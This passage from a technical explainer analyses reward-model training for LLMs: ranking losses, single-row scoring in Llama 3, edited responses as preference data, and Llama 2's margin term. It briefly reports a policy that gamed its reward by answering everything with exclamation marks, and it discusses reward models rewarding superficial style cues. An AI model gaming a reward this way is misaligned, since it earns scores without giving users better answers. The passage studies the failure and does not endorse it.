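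Under these assumptions, the estimates from both methods converge to the true weights as the number of rankings grows, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The pair-based loss therefore reaches the right answer even though it treats overlapping pairs as independent. It does waste some information, so with enough data its estimates vary more around the true weights than estimates from whole rankings do. This is because Plackett-Luce uses the correct probability of each ranking, while splitting the ranking replaces that probability with a product of pair probabilities.

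Zhu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three features, rankings of four or nine responses, and between 10 and 500 rankings. The whole-ranking method had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

Zhu and colleagues didn't simulate rankings of three, but their variance formulas suggest that the advantage of using whole rankings would be small. If all responses are equally good, the whole-ranking method needs about 12% fewer rankings of nine than the pairwise method to reach the same precision, 6% fewer rankings of four, and 4% fewer rankings of three. Collecting slightly more data would make up the difference. With less data, the theory doesn't clearly favour whole rankings. The proven limit on their error grows with the square of the number of responses, while the limit for pairs has no such factor. Zhu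 and colleagues suspect that the weakness is in their proof rather than in the method.

Even the 4% may not apply to edited responses, because the Plackett-Luce model has someone pick the best of three finished responses, and none of Meta's annotators did that. The two adjacent pairs match Meta's procedure more directly than either of the other losses, with one pair for each decision.

Adjacent pairs would be a poor choice for rankings like OpenAI's. Suppose response A has a Bradley-Terry strength of 2, and responses B and C each have a strength of 1. A should beat B with odds of 2 to 1. But if developers count only the rankings in which A and B are neighbours, the odds fall to 5 to 3, because this excludes the rankings with C in the middle, which favour A by 3 to 1. Meta's procedure avoids this bias because the annotator always compares the same two responses first and always places the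 edit directly above the chosen one.

Neither method solves a different problem that Zhu and colleagues identify: some responses rarely appear in the data, so their estimated rewards can be far too high. In their four-response example, a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward remains, on average, at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward, however many comparisons there are. A more cautious method that lowers the estimates for rarely seen responses reaches the best reward as data accumulate. For a reward model that has to score new responses, which responses the data cover could easily matter more than a 4% gain from the ranking loss.

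### Recent results on ranking losses

Training on whole rankings doesn't consistently give better experimental results than splitting them into pairs. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh showed that Plackett-Luce can, in theory, learn more from the same number of rankings when each ranking is longer. In their experiments, however, splitting the same rankings into pairs and using Bradley-Terry required less computation and gave better results.

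The same paper summarises work by Xu and Kankanhalli showing that both models become fragile when preferences are almost certain, meaning that a tiny change in one preference can cause a large change in another. Suppose the edited and chosen responses each beat the rejected one 99% of the time. Their scores must then be equal, so the edited response beats the chosen one 50% of the time. If the edited response instead beats the rejected one 99.9% of the time, a difference too small to measure without thousands of labels, its score rises by 2.3 and it beats the chosen one 91% of the time.

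Xu and Kankanhalli prove that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley-Terry, which is relevant to Meta's data because most of the preferences in it are nearly certain. Meta filters out slight preferences, and no annotator ranks an edit below the original, so the labels on edits contain none of the disagreement that would otherwise limit the reward gap. In practice, stopping training after one pass still limits the gap.

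*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses Plackett-Luce to rank comparisons instead of responses. It starts with ordinary pairs and sorts them by how strong the preference seems to be. For example, suppose all four annotators agreed on one pair and only three of the four agreed on another. The method puts the reward gaps of the two pairs into the Plackett-Luce formula in place of scores, with the unanimous pair first, and adds a fixed value of 0 in last place. Training pushes the unanimous pair's gap above the other pair's, and both gaps above zero, so that the preferred responses score higher. With a single pair, the formula becomes exp(gap) / [exp(gap) + 1], which is σ(gap), the Bradley-Terry probability.

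The team tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and four annotations for each comparison, and trained each version 30 times. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark with different data. Ranking the pairs by agreement between annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking them by the strength of preference that annotators stated ("slight" or "clear") raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Ranking by how quickly annotators answered, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is large, worked poorly.

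The gain from agreement suggests that a ranking loss can help when the order contains information that the pairs do not. A three-way ranking has no such information, because its three pairs fully determine the order. Any benefit of Plackett-Luce over a pairwise loss would have to come from using the same information more efficiently.

Kaufmann and colleagues also included a version that ranked the pairs at random. After three passes through the data, it did better than the ordinary loss on held-out MultiPref pairs, even though the random order contained no information, but it did not do better on RewardBench 2. The team attributes the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the more complicated loss limited overfitting. Replacing summed pairs with Plackett-Luce for edited responses could produce a similar effect. The two losses also have different gradients. When all three scores are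 equal, the upward gradient on the edited score is 1.0 with summed pairs and 0.67 with Plackett-Luce, so developers would need to match the weights and tune the learning rate for each loss before crediting either one with a better reward model.

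## What changes when all three responses are scored in one training row?

Developers usually turn a three-way ranking into three rows of text, each with the whole prompt followed by one response, and the network outputs one score per row. For Llama 3, Meta instead wrote the prompt once and put the two or three responses after it in random order, so one row yields all the scores. The ranking loss then compares the scores in the usual way.

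Meta reports that scoring all three responses in one row made training more efficient without a loss in accuracy in its ablations (experiments that change one part of a method to see its effect). It gives no figures for either claim and doesn't say how it measured accuracy.

### What the single row saves

Scoring all three responses in one row saves tokens because the row includes the prompt only once. In Llama 3's data, the prompt includes the earlier conversation. The average example has 1,041.6 tokens, of which the response takes up 284.0, leaving 757.6 for the prompt. Three separate rows therefore use 3 × 1,041.6, or about 3,125 tokens, while one combined row uses 757.6 + 3 × 284.0, or about 1,610, which is 48% fewer. For an ordinary comparison with two responses, the saving is 36%.

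The same calculation for each part of the data, with three responses:

| Data | Context | Response | Three rows | One row | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General English | 729.2 | 271.2 | 3,001 | 1,543 | 49% |
| Coding | 1,158.1 | 462.9 | 4,863 | 2,547 | 48% |
| Multilingual | 878.5 | 420.9 | 3,898 | 2,141 | 45% |
| Reasoning and tools | 577.8 | 129.9 | 2,123 | 968 | 54% |
| All | 757.6 | 284.0 | 3,125 | 1,610 | 48% |

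This calculation uses averages and assumes that edited responses are as long as the others and that annotators edited typical conversations. Meta has published nothing on either assumption. *DualKV* (2026) gives a general formula in which separate rows contain N(P + R) / (P + NR) times as many tokens as a single row, where N is the number of responses, R is the number of tokens in each response and P is the number of tokens in the prompt. For three responses and Llama 3's average prompt and response lengths, the ratio is 1.94.

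The saving in time can be smaller. Most of the network's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the work of attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, grows roughly with the square of the row's length. On the same averages, one row needs only about 20% fewer token-to-token comparisons than three separate rows. The saving would be about 35% if the single row didn't also compare tokens across responses.

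### Why Meta calls it an approximation

Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so each token can use only what comes before it in the row. A response in its own row has only the prompt before it, but in Llama 3's layout one or two of the other responses may also come before it.

Suppose the responses in the train example are in the order rejected, edited, chosen. The score of the rejected response ("15:05") depends only on the prompt and the response itself. The edited response's score can also depend on the rejected response, and the chosen response's score can depend on both of the others. The same three responses could get different scores in another order. If the responses are of average length, the chosen response also starts hundreds of tokens further from the prompt than it would in its own row.

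Training rows hold at most three responses, but rejection sampling involves many more, so Meta probably scores each response in its own row when it uses the reward model.

Training includes some practice at scoring responses alone. The network scores the first response in every row exactly as if it were alone, and because the order is random, each response in a three-way ranking has a one in three chance of coming first. But a model that ranks responses correctly within a row may still score them badly alone. For example, a reward model could give every first response 0, give the second +3 if it is better than the first and −3 if it is worse, and then score the third above, below or between them according to its rank. This model would rank every training row correctly and have a low loss, but it would give every response 0 when scoring it alone.

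A real network is unlikely to go that far. In a two-response row, the loss pushes equally hard on both responses' scores, and a network can recognise a wrong sum or a rude tone without comparing the response with another. But the loss doesn't penalise a partial version of the problem. Meta's finding of equal accuracy would be good evidence against it if Meta scored each test response on its own, but the test could have missed it if Meta scored them together, as in training.

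### What shuffling removes and what it may leave

If the edited response always came first, the network could learn to give the first response a high score and ignore the text. Randomizing the order makes position uninformative. Models that read two answers together do learn to rely on position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the two answers lowered one judge model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 75.8 to 29.6. The paper's own model, trained with random ordering, was much more stable.

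However, shuffling doesn't change how similar the responses are. After a light edit, the row holds two nearly identical responses and a different one, which is always the rejected response. If "15:05" comes after two responses that both give 15:45, the network can give it a lower score because it differs, without calculating when the train arrives.

When the network scores the last response in the row, it has access to all three texts. If the last response differs from two similar texts, it must be the rejected one, and if it closely resembles one of the others, it must be the edited or the chosen one. Averaged over the six possible orders, this clue is enough to rank correctly two thirds of the pairs that include the rejected response. It doesn't distinguish the edited response from the chosen one, and it disappears if the annotator rewrites the response completely.

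The layout suggests that reward models learn this shortcut, but nobody appears to have published a test that settles whether they do. If they do, the shortcut would waste training data more than it would cause wrong scores, since a response scored alone has no near-copies beside it. The network would learn little about arithmetic from pairs it can already order by resemblance. One test would be to place a correct answer after two near-identical wrong ones and check whether it scores lower than it does alone.

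*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found evidence that near-copies affect judgements in a different kind of model, Jev, which chooses among options presented together. Adding a paraphrase of a wrong answer raised the odds of the right answer against the original wrong one, on average by a factor of about 1.8 when the paraphrase came first in the list and 1.4 when it came last. The paraphrase took probability away from the option it resembled. Llama 3's data would encourage the opposite, because its near-copies are always the better responses.

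### Hiding the responses from each other

Developers can keep the single row and still get exact scores by using an attention mask, which controls which tokens each token may use. The mask lets the tokens in a response use the prompt and the earlier part of the same response, but not the other responses. Developers also reset the position numbers so that every response starts right after the prompt. If the prompt has 758 tokens, all three responses start at position 759.

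The network then performs the same calculation for each response as it would in separate rows. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) uses this method for DPO, with the chosen and rejected responses in one row. *Prefix Grouper* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradients are also identical in a related form of reinforcement learning, so training should proceed as it would with separate rows.

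With such a mask, the order of the responses no longer matters and there is no odd one out to detect. *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that ranks search results while hiding them from each other. Reversing or shuffling the results didn't significantly reduce its performance, even though it was trained only on results in their original order.

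Meta doesn't state which mask it used, but its wording suggests ordinary attention. With a full mask and reset positions, the scores would be exact, so Meta would have had no reason to call the layout an approximation or to shuffle the responses. Ordinary attention may also have been more convenient, since PyTorch's FlexAttention, which Wang and Hegde used to run full masks efficiently, came out in August 2024, a month after the Llama 3 paper.

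### Measured savings from sharing the prompt

Wang and Hegde compared their method with separate rows processed by FlashAttention-3, a faster attention program that doesn't easily support such masks. They also tried both layouts with packing, which fills each row with several training examples to avoid wasted space. The ideal speed-up in the table comes from their formula and the median ratio of prompt to response length, assuming that time is proportional to tokens.

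| Dataset | Median length (tokens) | Prompt length / response length | Ideal speed-up | Measured | Measured with packing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capybara | 1,160 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF | 186 | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO | 872 | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| TLDR | 416 | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Tulu-Helpsteer | 775 | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
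| UltraFeedback | 409 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Short examples gain little without packing, because fixed costs such as reading the network's weights from memory take up a larger share of the time. Llama 3's average example is closest in length to Capybara's and has a ratio of 2.67, which gives an ideal speed-up of 1.57 with two responses. It seems plausible that the real speed-up would be somewhat lower, and it should be larger with three responses.

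Wang and Hegde also checked quality by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several batch sizes. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.0 to 7.4 with shared prompts and packing, compared with 7.0 to 7.2 with separate rows and 6.4 before DPO.

Cho (2026), in *Preference Packing*, proposes the same kind of mask for both reward models and DPO, with any number of responses. In tests on small models, training took 20% to 22% less time. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of at least 37%, but it comes from multiplying measured time by measured memory use, which assumes that developers can turn all the freed memory into larger batches. For DPO on a 72-billion-parameter model, the method alone made training 1.53 times as fast, grouping examples of similar length made it 2.62 times as fast, and the two together made it 3.22 times as fast.

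Cho warns that the method can increase computation when responses are longer than the prompt, as they often are with reasoning models. Better software may reduce this by skipping the hidden parts of a row more efficiently. *FlashMask-3* (2026) reports 55.3% higher attention throughput than FlexAttention, averaged over many kinds of mask.

### Letting responses see each other on purpose

Responses can also be put in one row so that the model can compare them. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for questions about images and videos that reads all the candidate responses together and can use earlier ones when processing later ones. The responses are shuffled during training. The model reads them together in use as well as in training, so it avoids the mismatch in Llama 3's layout. It was about 1.9 times as fast as separate scoring with two responses,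 and up to 3.9 times as fast with four on video, where the prompt is very long.

The team trained joint and separate versions of two base models on the same 73,000 examples. With one base model, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% for joint scoring and 54.0% for separate scoring. With the other, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring was more accurate on all three image benchmarks that use pairs, while joint scoring was more accurate on both benchmarks with four responses and on the video pairs. The two versions also used different losses for examples with more than two responses. No version blocked attention between responses in the same row, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that attention.

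Yang and colleagues then used both kinds of reward model for reinforcement learning. The policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with the best version of separate scoring. Two of the four runs with separate scoring failed badly, and in one of them the policy learned to answer everything with exclamation marks. But those two runs also had a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model (0.02 compared with 0.05), which makes such failures more likely.

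*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) more closely tests the effect of making candidates in a row visible to each other, using automatic marking of school answers. The network received a student's answer in one row with descriptions of all the possible marks, and scored how well each description fitted. Letting it use earlier descriptions when processing later ones could help on the dataset used for training but hurt on new datasets with different marking schemes. Hiding the descriptions from each other and resetting their positions gave substantial gains on a Portuguese dataset, which differed most from the training data. There is a similar change between training and use if Llama 3's reward model is trained on responses that share a row and then scores each one separately.

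## What can an edited response teach a reward model, and where can it mislead?

Two responses from different models usually differ in many ways, and the annotator's choice doesn't show which difference decided it. In the train example, the chosen response has the correct arrival time and the general advice about delays, and the rejected response has neither. With the scores from the worked example, training on this pair alone gives both features the same upward push of 0.269, although the annotator disliked the advice enough to delete it.

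The edit separates the two features, because the edited and chosen responses differ only in the advice and the added words "if the train is on time". Once the loss includes all three pairs, training lowers the reward for the advice instead of raising it. Ordinary comparisons could teach the reward model the same thing only if other pairs contained a right answer without advice or a wrong answer with it.

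*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It divides the features of a response into causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, which determine its quality, and spurious attributes, such as length, which only tend to accompany it. In the paper's idealised model, each training pair changes one causal attribute and holds the others fixed. The error in the learned reward then depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and the number of pairs, and only weakly on the number of spurious attributes. Increasing the spurious attributes from a hundred to a thousand would raise the part of the error that depends on them by roughly a fifth.

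The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't change a spurious one, but real edits often change both. For example, deleting the advice also shortens the response. The argument is even weaker when the annotator writes feedback and the model revises its own response, because the model may rewrite every sentence. The revision can then differ from the original in as many ways as two ordinary responses differ from each other.

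An edited response can also be better than anything the current models write. Comparing two model responses teaches the reward model about the quality that the models already reach, but developers use its scores to train the policy to exceed it. If both original responses had included the unwanted advice, choosing between them could not have shown that leaving it out was better.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models for writing quality on expert edits instead of ordinary comparisons. Experts had improved 1,282 machine-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, and the team used 1,000 of them for training. Some of the models pick the better of two paragraphs and others predict a quality score from 1 to 10, and none was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, the edit-trained models reached 74%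 accuracy, while language models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did little better than chance. So a thousand edits can be enough to teach a reward model something useful about prose. The result doesn't show that edits teach more per example than ordinary comparisons, because the team didn't train a matching model on a thousand comparisons.

### Small differences and weak training signals

An edited response's similarity to the original makes it informative but can also weaken its effect on training. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of a training step depends on both the gradient weight, 1 − σ(gap), and the distance between the two responses' hidden states.

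This follows from how the final layer works. It computes a score as w · h + b, where h is the hidden state at the last token, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. The reward gap is therefore w · [h(better) − h(worse)], and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

−[1 − σ(gap)] × [h(better) − h(worse)]

The length of this gradient equals the gradient weight times the distance between the hidden states. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form.

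Suppose the reward model gives both responses the same score in each of two pairs, so each pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. If the hidden states are 10 units apart in the first pair and 1 unit apart in the second, the final-layer gradients have lengths 5 and 0.5. The reward gap is the dot product of w and the difference between hidden states, so a gradient step on w widens the gap in proportion to the distance squared, or a hundred times as much for the first pair.

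The second pair catches up somewhat because its gap stays small, which keeps its gradient weight near 0.5, while the first pair's weight soon drops. But reward models usually train for only one pass through the data, which leaves little time to catch up.

In the worked example with three responses, the pair of edited and chosen responses had the largest gradient weight, 0.450, because their scores were close. If their hidden states were a fifth as far apart as those in the other two pairs, the pair's relative effect on the final layer would be 0.090, compared with 0.269 and 0.231 for the pairs that include the rejected response. The reward model would then learn mostly from the difference between right and wrong arrival times, and only a little from the annotator's edit.

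Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where pairs with more distant hidden states produced larger gradients than other pairs with nearly the same gradient weight. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs resemble edits, such as a correct program paired with a nearly identical one that contains a logical error.

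Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's own distance. If the average is 5, the pair at distance 10 gets a factor of 0.5 and the pair at distance 1 gets a factor of 5, so both gradients in the final layer have length 2.5. The average is a running one, because distances change as the network trains. The team compared NormBT with the ordinary loss on two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each:

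| Base model and training data | RewardBench average, ordinary loss | RewardBench average, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

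Reasoning scores rose the most, as the theory predicts, and for one model examined more closely, the extra correct answers came mainly from pairs with small distances. Some other scores fell, for example the chat score with Llama on the Skywork data, which dropped from 86.03 to 83.80. On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark, NormBT raised one model's average from 30.08 to 34.17.

Xie and colleagues didn't test NormBT on human edits, where it could backfire because the lightest edits would get the largest factors even when they barely improve the response. The method is also sensitive to how it scales the factors. Without the running average, Gemma's score on Unified-Feedback dropped to 67.78, well below its score with the ordinary loss.

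Other evidence suggests that similar pairs do little harm. For *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured the similarity of the two responses in each pair across four public datasets, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They then trained reward models either on dissimilar pairs only (cosine similarity below 0.8) or on a random sample of the same size. The choice made little difference for models with at least a billion parameters. Only the smallest model, with 350 million, often did better when trained on dissimilar pairs. But the random sample also contained dissimilar pairs, so a larger model could have learned most of what it needed from those. The experiment also used ordinary comparisons, in which even similar responses probably differ more than a response and its lightly edited version.

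### Edits near the end of a response

Annotators can edit any part of a response, but reward models seem able to learn most of what they need from the beginning. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every training pair down to their first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of tokens, and trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on what was left. These are their overall RewardBench scores:

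| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |

Removing half of every response barely lowered the total score, and with the RLHFlow data it raised it. Some individual scores changed much more. The reasoning score rose from 59.84 to 83.74 with the RLHFlow data, while the chat score fell from 80.73 to 73.18 with the Skywork data, so small differences in the table mean little. A second experiment on UltraFeedback, with separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, gave steadier results. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 88% with the first half, 85.5% with the first 30% and 70.5% with the first 10%.

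Reward models may still use the ends of responses. Two independently written responses usually differ from the first sentence on, and a wrong answer at the start is rarely corrected later, so the beginning is a good guide to the annotator's choice. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the question is whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and each response answers it in the first sentence. Later text also carries some information about the choice. When the team scored the responses with a DPO-trained policy, the policy's agreement with the annotators rose as it scored more of each response.

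An edited response often begins exactly like its source. If the annotator changed only the last line, the first halves are identical and no reward model could score them differently. A reward model that had learned to rely on openings would give the two full responses nearly the same score.

Training on full responses could correct this tendency, since the model can lower the loss on such a pair only by using the changed line. Late edits might therefore be especially useful, although the correction would be slow because the two responses differ so little. Qi and colleagues did not use edited pairs in their experiments. A direct test would compare a reward model's accuracy on edits near the start of a response with its accuracy on edits near the end.

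### Length and traces of the editor

The loss favours whatever distinguishes edited responses from the others, whether or not it makes them better. In the worked example with all three pairs, the words "if the train is on time" appear only in the edited response and get an upward push of 0.682, more than the correct arrival time gets. One odd phrase does little harm, but a habit that many editors share would get such a push in many rankings.

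Edited responses could mislead a reward model about length. NVIDIA's editors made code responses much longer on average and multilingual ones slightly shorter, so a reward model could learn from such edits that good code answers are long. *Style Over Substance* (2023) planted factual and grammatical errors in machine-written answers and found that crowd workers were biased towards long answers and had a limited ability to check facts. An annotator with these weaknesses might pad a response, and the padded version would automatically rank as an improvement.

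A reward model may also learn to recognise whether a human or a machine wrote a text. *ReMoDetect* (2024) reports that an existing reward model scored responses from aligned language models higher than human writing, and uses this difference to detect machine-written text. To make detection more accurate, it trains the reward model further on three-way rankings, with the machine's response first, a human response partly rephrased by a language model second, and the original human response last. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) also uses rewards for detection.

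Llama 3's rankings have a similar structure, but reversed. When annotators edit by hand, the top response is machine text partly rewritten by a person, and the other two are entirely machine-written. A reward model could rank the edited response first just by detecting the human wording. The policy would then score higher by imitating the annotators' style, including their spelling mistakes.

Hand-edited responses might partly offset a bias towards machine-written text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model rate stories without telling them who had written each one. The language model systematically favoured machine-written stories, and its ratings differed significantly from the human ones on all 11 aspects of creativity. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example in which a language model prefers its own paragraph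 to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature. Reward models start out as language models, so they may share this bias.

Some traces of machine writing are also real faults. In the early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in its training data, which was mostly model-generated. A reward model that learns from edits to score such responses lower has learned something about quality, even if it has also learned to recognise machine-written text.

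The writing-quality models provide some evidence that edits can teach a reward model more than how to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Nine experienced writers judged texts that were all machine-written, and they agreed with the best reward model 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 72.2% when the model's scores differed by more than one point. A model that had only learned to distinguish human from machine writing could not have produced this result, although some of the texts may have sounded more human than others.

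Developers can try to keep a reward model from relying on superficial clues. For each training pair, *DynaCF* (2026) creates copies that change surface features but keep the main content of the chosen response. It uses fixed rules rather than free rewriting by a language model, and for mathematics and code it checks that details such as numbers stay the same. The same idea would work as a test of a reward model trained on edits. An annotator could reword a response without improving it, and if the score still rose, the reward model would be responding to the editor's style.

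### When the edit is no improvement

Meta's ranking treats every edit as an improvement, so a careless edit can train the reward model to prefer an error. If the annotator deletes the advice about delays but mistypes the time as 15:54, the ranking places a wrong time above the right one, even though the annotator chose the response with the right time. In the worked example, "15:54" would get an upward push of 0.682, and "15:45", which appears only in the chosen response, would get a downward push of 0.181.

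Reward models can tolerate quite a few wrong labels. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs in each of four datasets, and the reward models trained on this data kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These figures overstate how well the models held up, because random guessing already gets half of the pairs right. A model that drops from 70% to 63% accuracy keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. The swaps mainly made the reward models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards 50% but often leaving the order of the scores unchanged.

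However, Shen and colleagues swapped the labels at random, so the errors had no pattern that a reward model could learn. Bad edits may well follow a pattern. NVIDIA's early editors, for example, often deleted text when the feedback asked for something else. If many annotators cut difficult passages instead of fixing them, the reward model could learn to prefer answers without those passages, and more data of the same kind would reinforce that preference.

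Blind comparisons of a few hundred edited and chosen responses would show how often the assumed order is wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Making responses worse on purpose

Developers can also make training pairs by damaging good responses, as Meta did for Llama 3's image reward model. Srivastava and colleagues use a method called Crome to both damage and improve text responses.

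A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists the attributes that matter for a good answer to the prompt, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites a response to change one attribute, keeping the rest as similar as possible. In the train example, it could correct the arrival time in the rejected response or introduce an error into the chosen one. After checking the rewrites, the team keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

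Crome also adds ties. It takes two responses and attaches them to an unrelated prompt, for instance "What is the capital of Peru?" Neither 15:45 nor 15:05 answers this question, so the two responses should get the same score, however much they differ in length or tone. For these pairs the loss is

loss = −½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap)

which is smallest, at 0.693, when the gap is zero. A gap of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.127.

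Srivastava and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with the ordinary method and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Their average scores on RewardBench were:

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 |

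Comparing Crome with RRM is fairer than comparing it with ordinary training, which used less data. Safety improved the most. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the safety score was 69.30 with ordinary training, 73.13 with RRM and 84.05 with Crome. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, RRM did better than Crome with the two larger base models.

The team also tested whether the reward models still ranked responses correctly after changes that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. A version of Crome that reads both responses together did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. In another test, reward models picked the best of 32 responses to each prompt. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 21.9% of the time, and called the rest ties. However, GPT-4 may share some biases with the language model that rewrote the training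 data.

Srivastava and colleagues tried several ways of creating ties, and every version trained with ties beat the version trained only on improved and damaged responses. Llama 3's rankings, as Meta describes them, contain no ties, so the reward model gets no examples of changes that make no difference. Developers could add ties with little extra work by attaching existing pairs of edited and chosen responses to unrelated prompts. The reward model would then learn to give no credit for a phrase such as "if the train is on time" in an answer about Peru.

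Machine rewriting costs much less than human editing, but the results depend on the model used. For the version of Crome that reads both responses together, replacing Gemini with the smaller Gemma 3 27B lowered the RewardBench average from 87.84 to 85.15, still above RRM's 82.53. The language model also determines which attributes matter, whereas a human edit can reveal a fault nobody had listed, such as unrequested advice about late trains.

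## What does the margin term do to the reward scores?

The ordinary pairwise ranking loss ignores the annotator's rating and treats a pair the same way whether one response is barely better or far better. For Llama 2, Meta put the rating into the loss as a number, the margin, so that the reward model would learn to score very different responses further apart. Touvron and colleagues write the loss as

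loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where the margin m depends only on the preference rating. They tried two sets of values:

| Preference rating | Small margin | Large margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

Pairs with the lowest rating have a margin of zero, so they keep the ordinary loss. The margin appears only in training.

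### A head start for the rejected response

The margin shifts the loss curve sideways. With a margin of 3, a pair with a reward gap of 4 has the same loss and gradient weight as a pair with a gap of 1 under the ordinary loss. The gradient weight is now 1 − σ(gap − m):

| Reward gap | No margin | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
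| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

The margin has the most effect on pairs the reward model already orders correctly. A margin of 3 raises the weight from 0.27 to 0.88 at a gap of 1, and makes it about ten times as large at a gap of 3. At a gap of −2, where the order is wrong, the weight is already close to its maximum of 1, so the same margin raises it by only 13%.

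The same formula in terms of Bradley-Terry strengths is

σ(gap − m) = exp(r(chosen)) / [exp(r(chosen)) + exp(m) × exp(r(rejected))]

so the margin multiplies the strength of the rejected response by exp(m). For m = 3 that is a factor of about 20. The chosen response has to beat an opponent with a large head start, and the reward model can lower the loss only by moving the scores further apart.

With Llama 2's loss, training continues to widen the gap between two scores after it reaches the margin. When the gap equals the margin, the gradient weight is still 0.5, the same as for a pair with equal scores and no margin. In the hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), the margin is a minimum distance, and the loss drops to zero once the gap reaches m.

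If everyone prefers the same response, the gap between the two responses' scores grows without limit with or without a margin, and the margin only makes it grow faster. If the scores start equal and can move freely, ten gradient steps of size 0.5 give a gap of 2.26 without a margin and 4.83 with a margin of 3. The difference matters in practice because training usually stops after one pass through the data.

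### Where the gap settles when annotators disagree

When judgements of a pair differ, the gap between its two reward scores has a finite value, and we can calculate how the margin changes it. The results below are derived from the formula, not taken from published findings. They assume unlimited judgements of one pair and scores that can move freely.

Suppose a share p of the annotators prefers response A to response B, the rest prefer B, and all of them give a rating with the same margin m. Let d be r(A) − r(B). Judgements in favour of A push d up and judgements in favour of B push it down, and the two balance when

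p × [1 − σ(d − m)] = (1 − p) × [1 − σ(−d − m)]

Writing x for exp(d) and c for exp(−m) turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)c·x² − (2p − 1)·x − p·c = 0

The logarithm of its positive solution is the best gap. Without a margin, c is 1 and the solution is x = p / (1 − p), so the gap is the logarithm of the odds, as before. For other margins:

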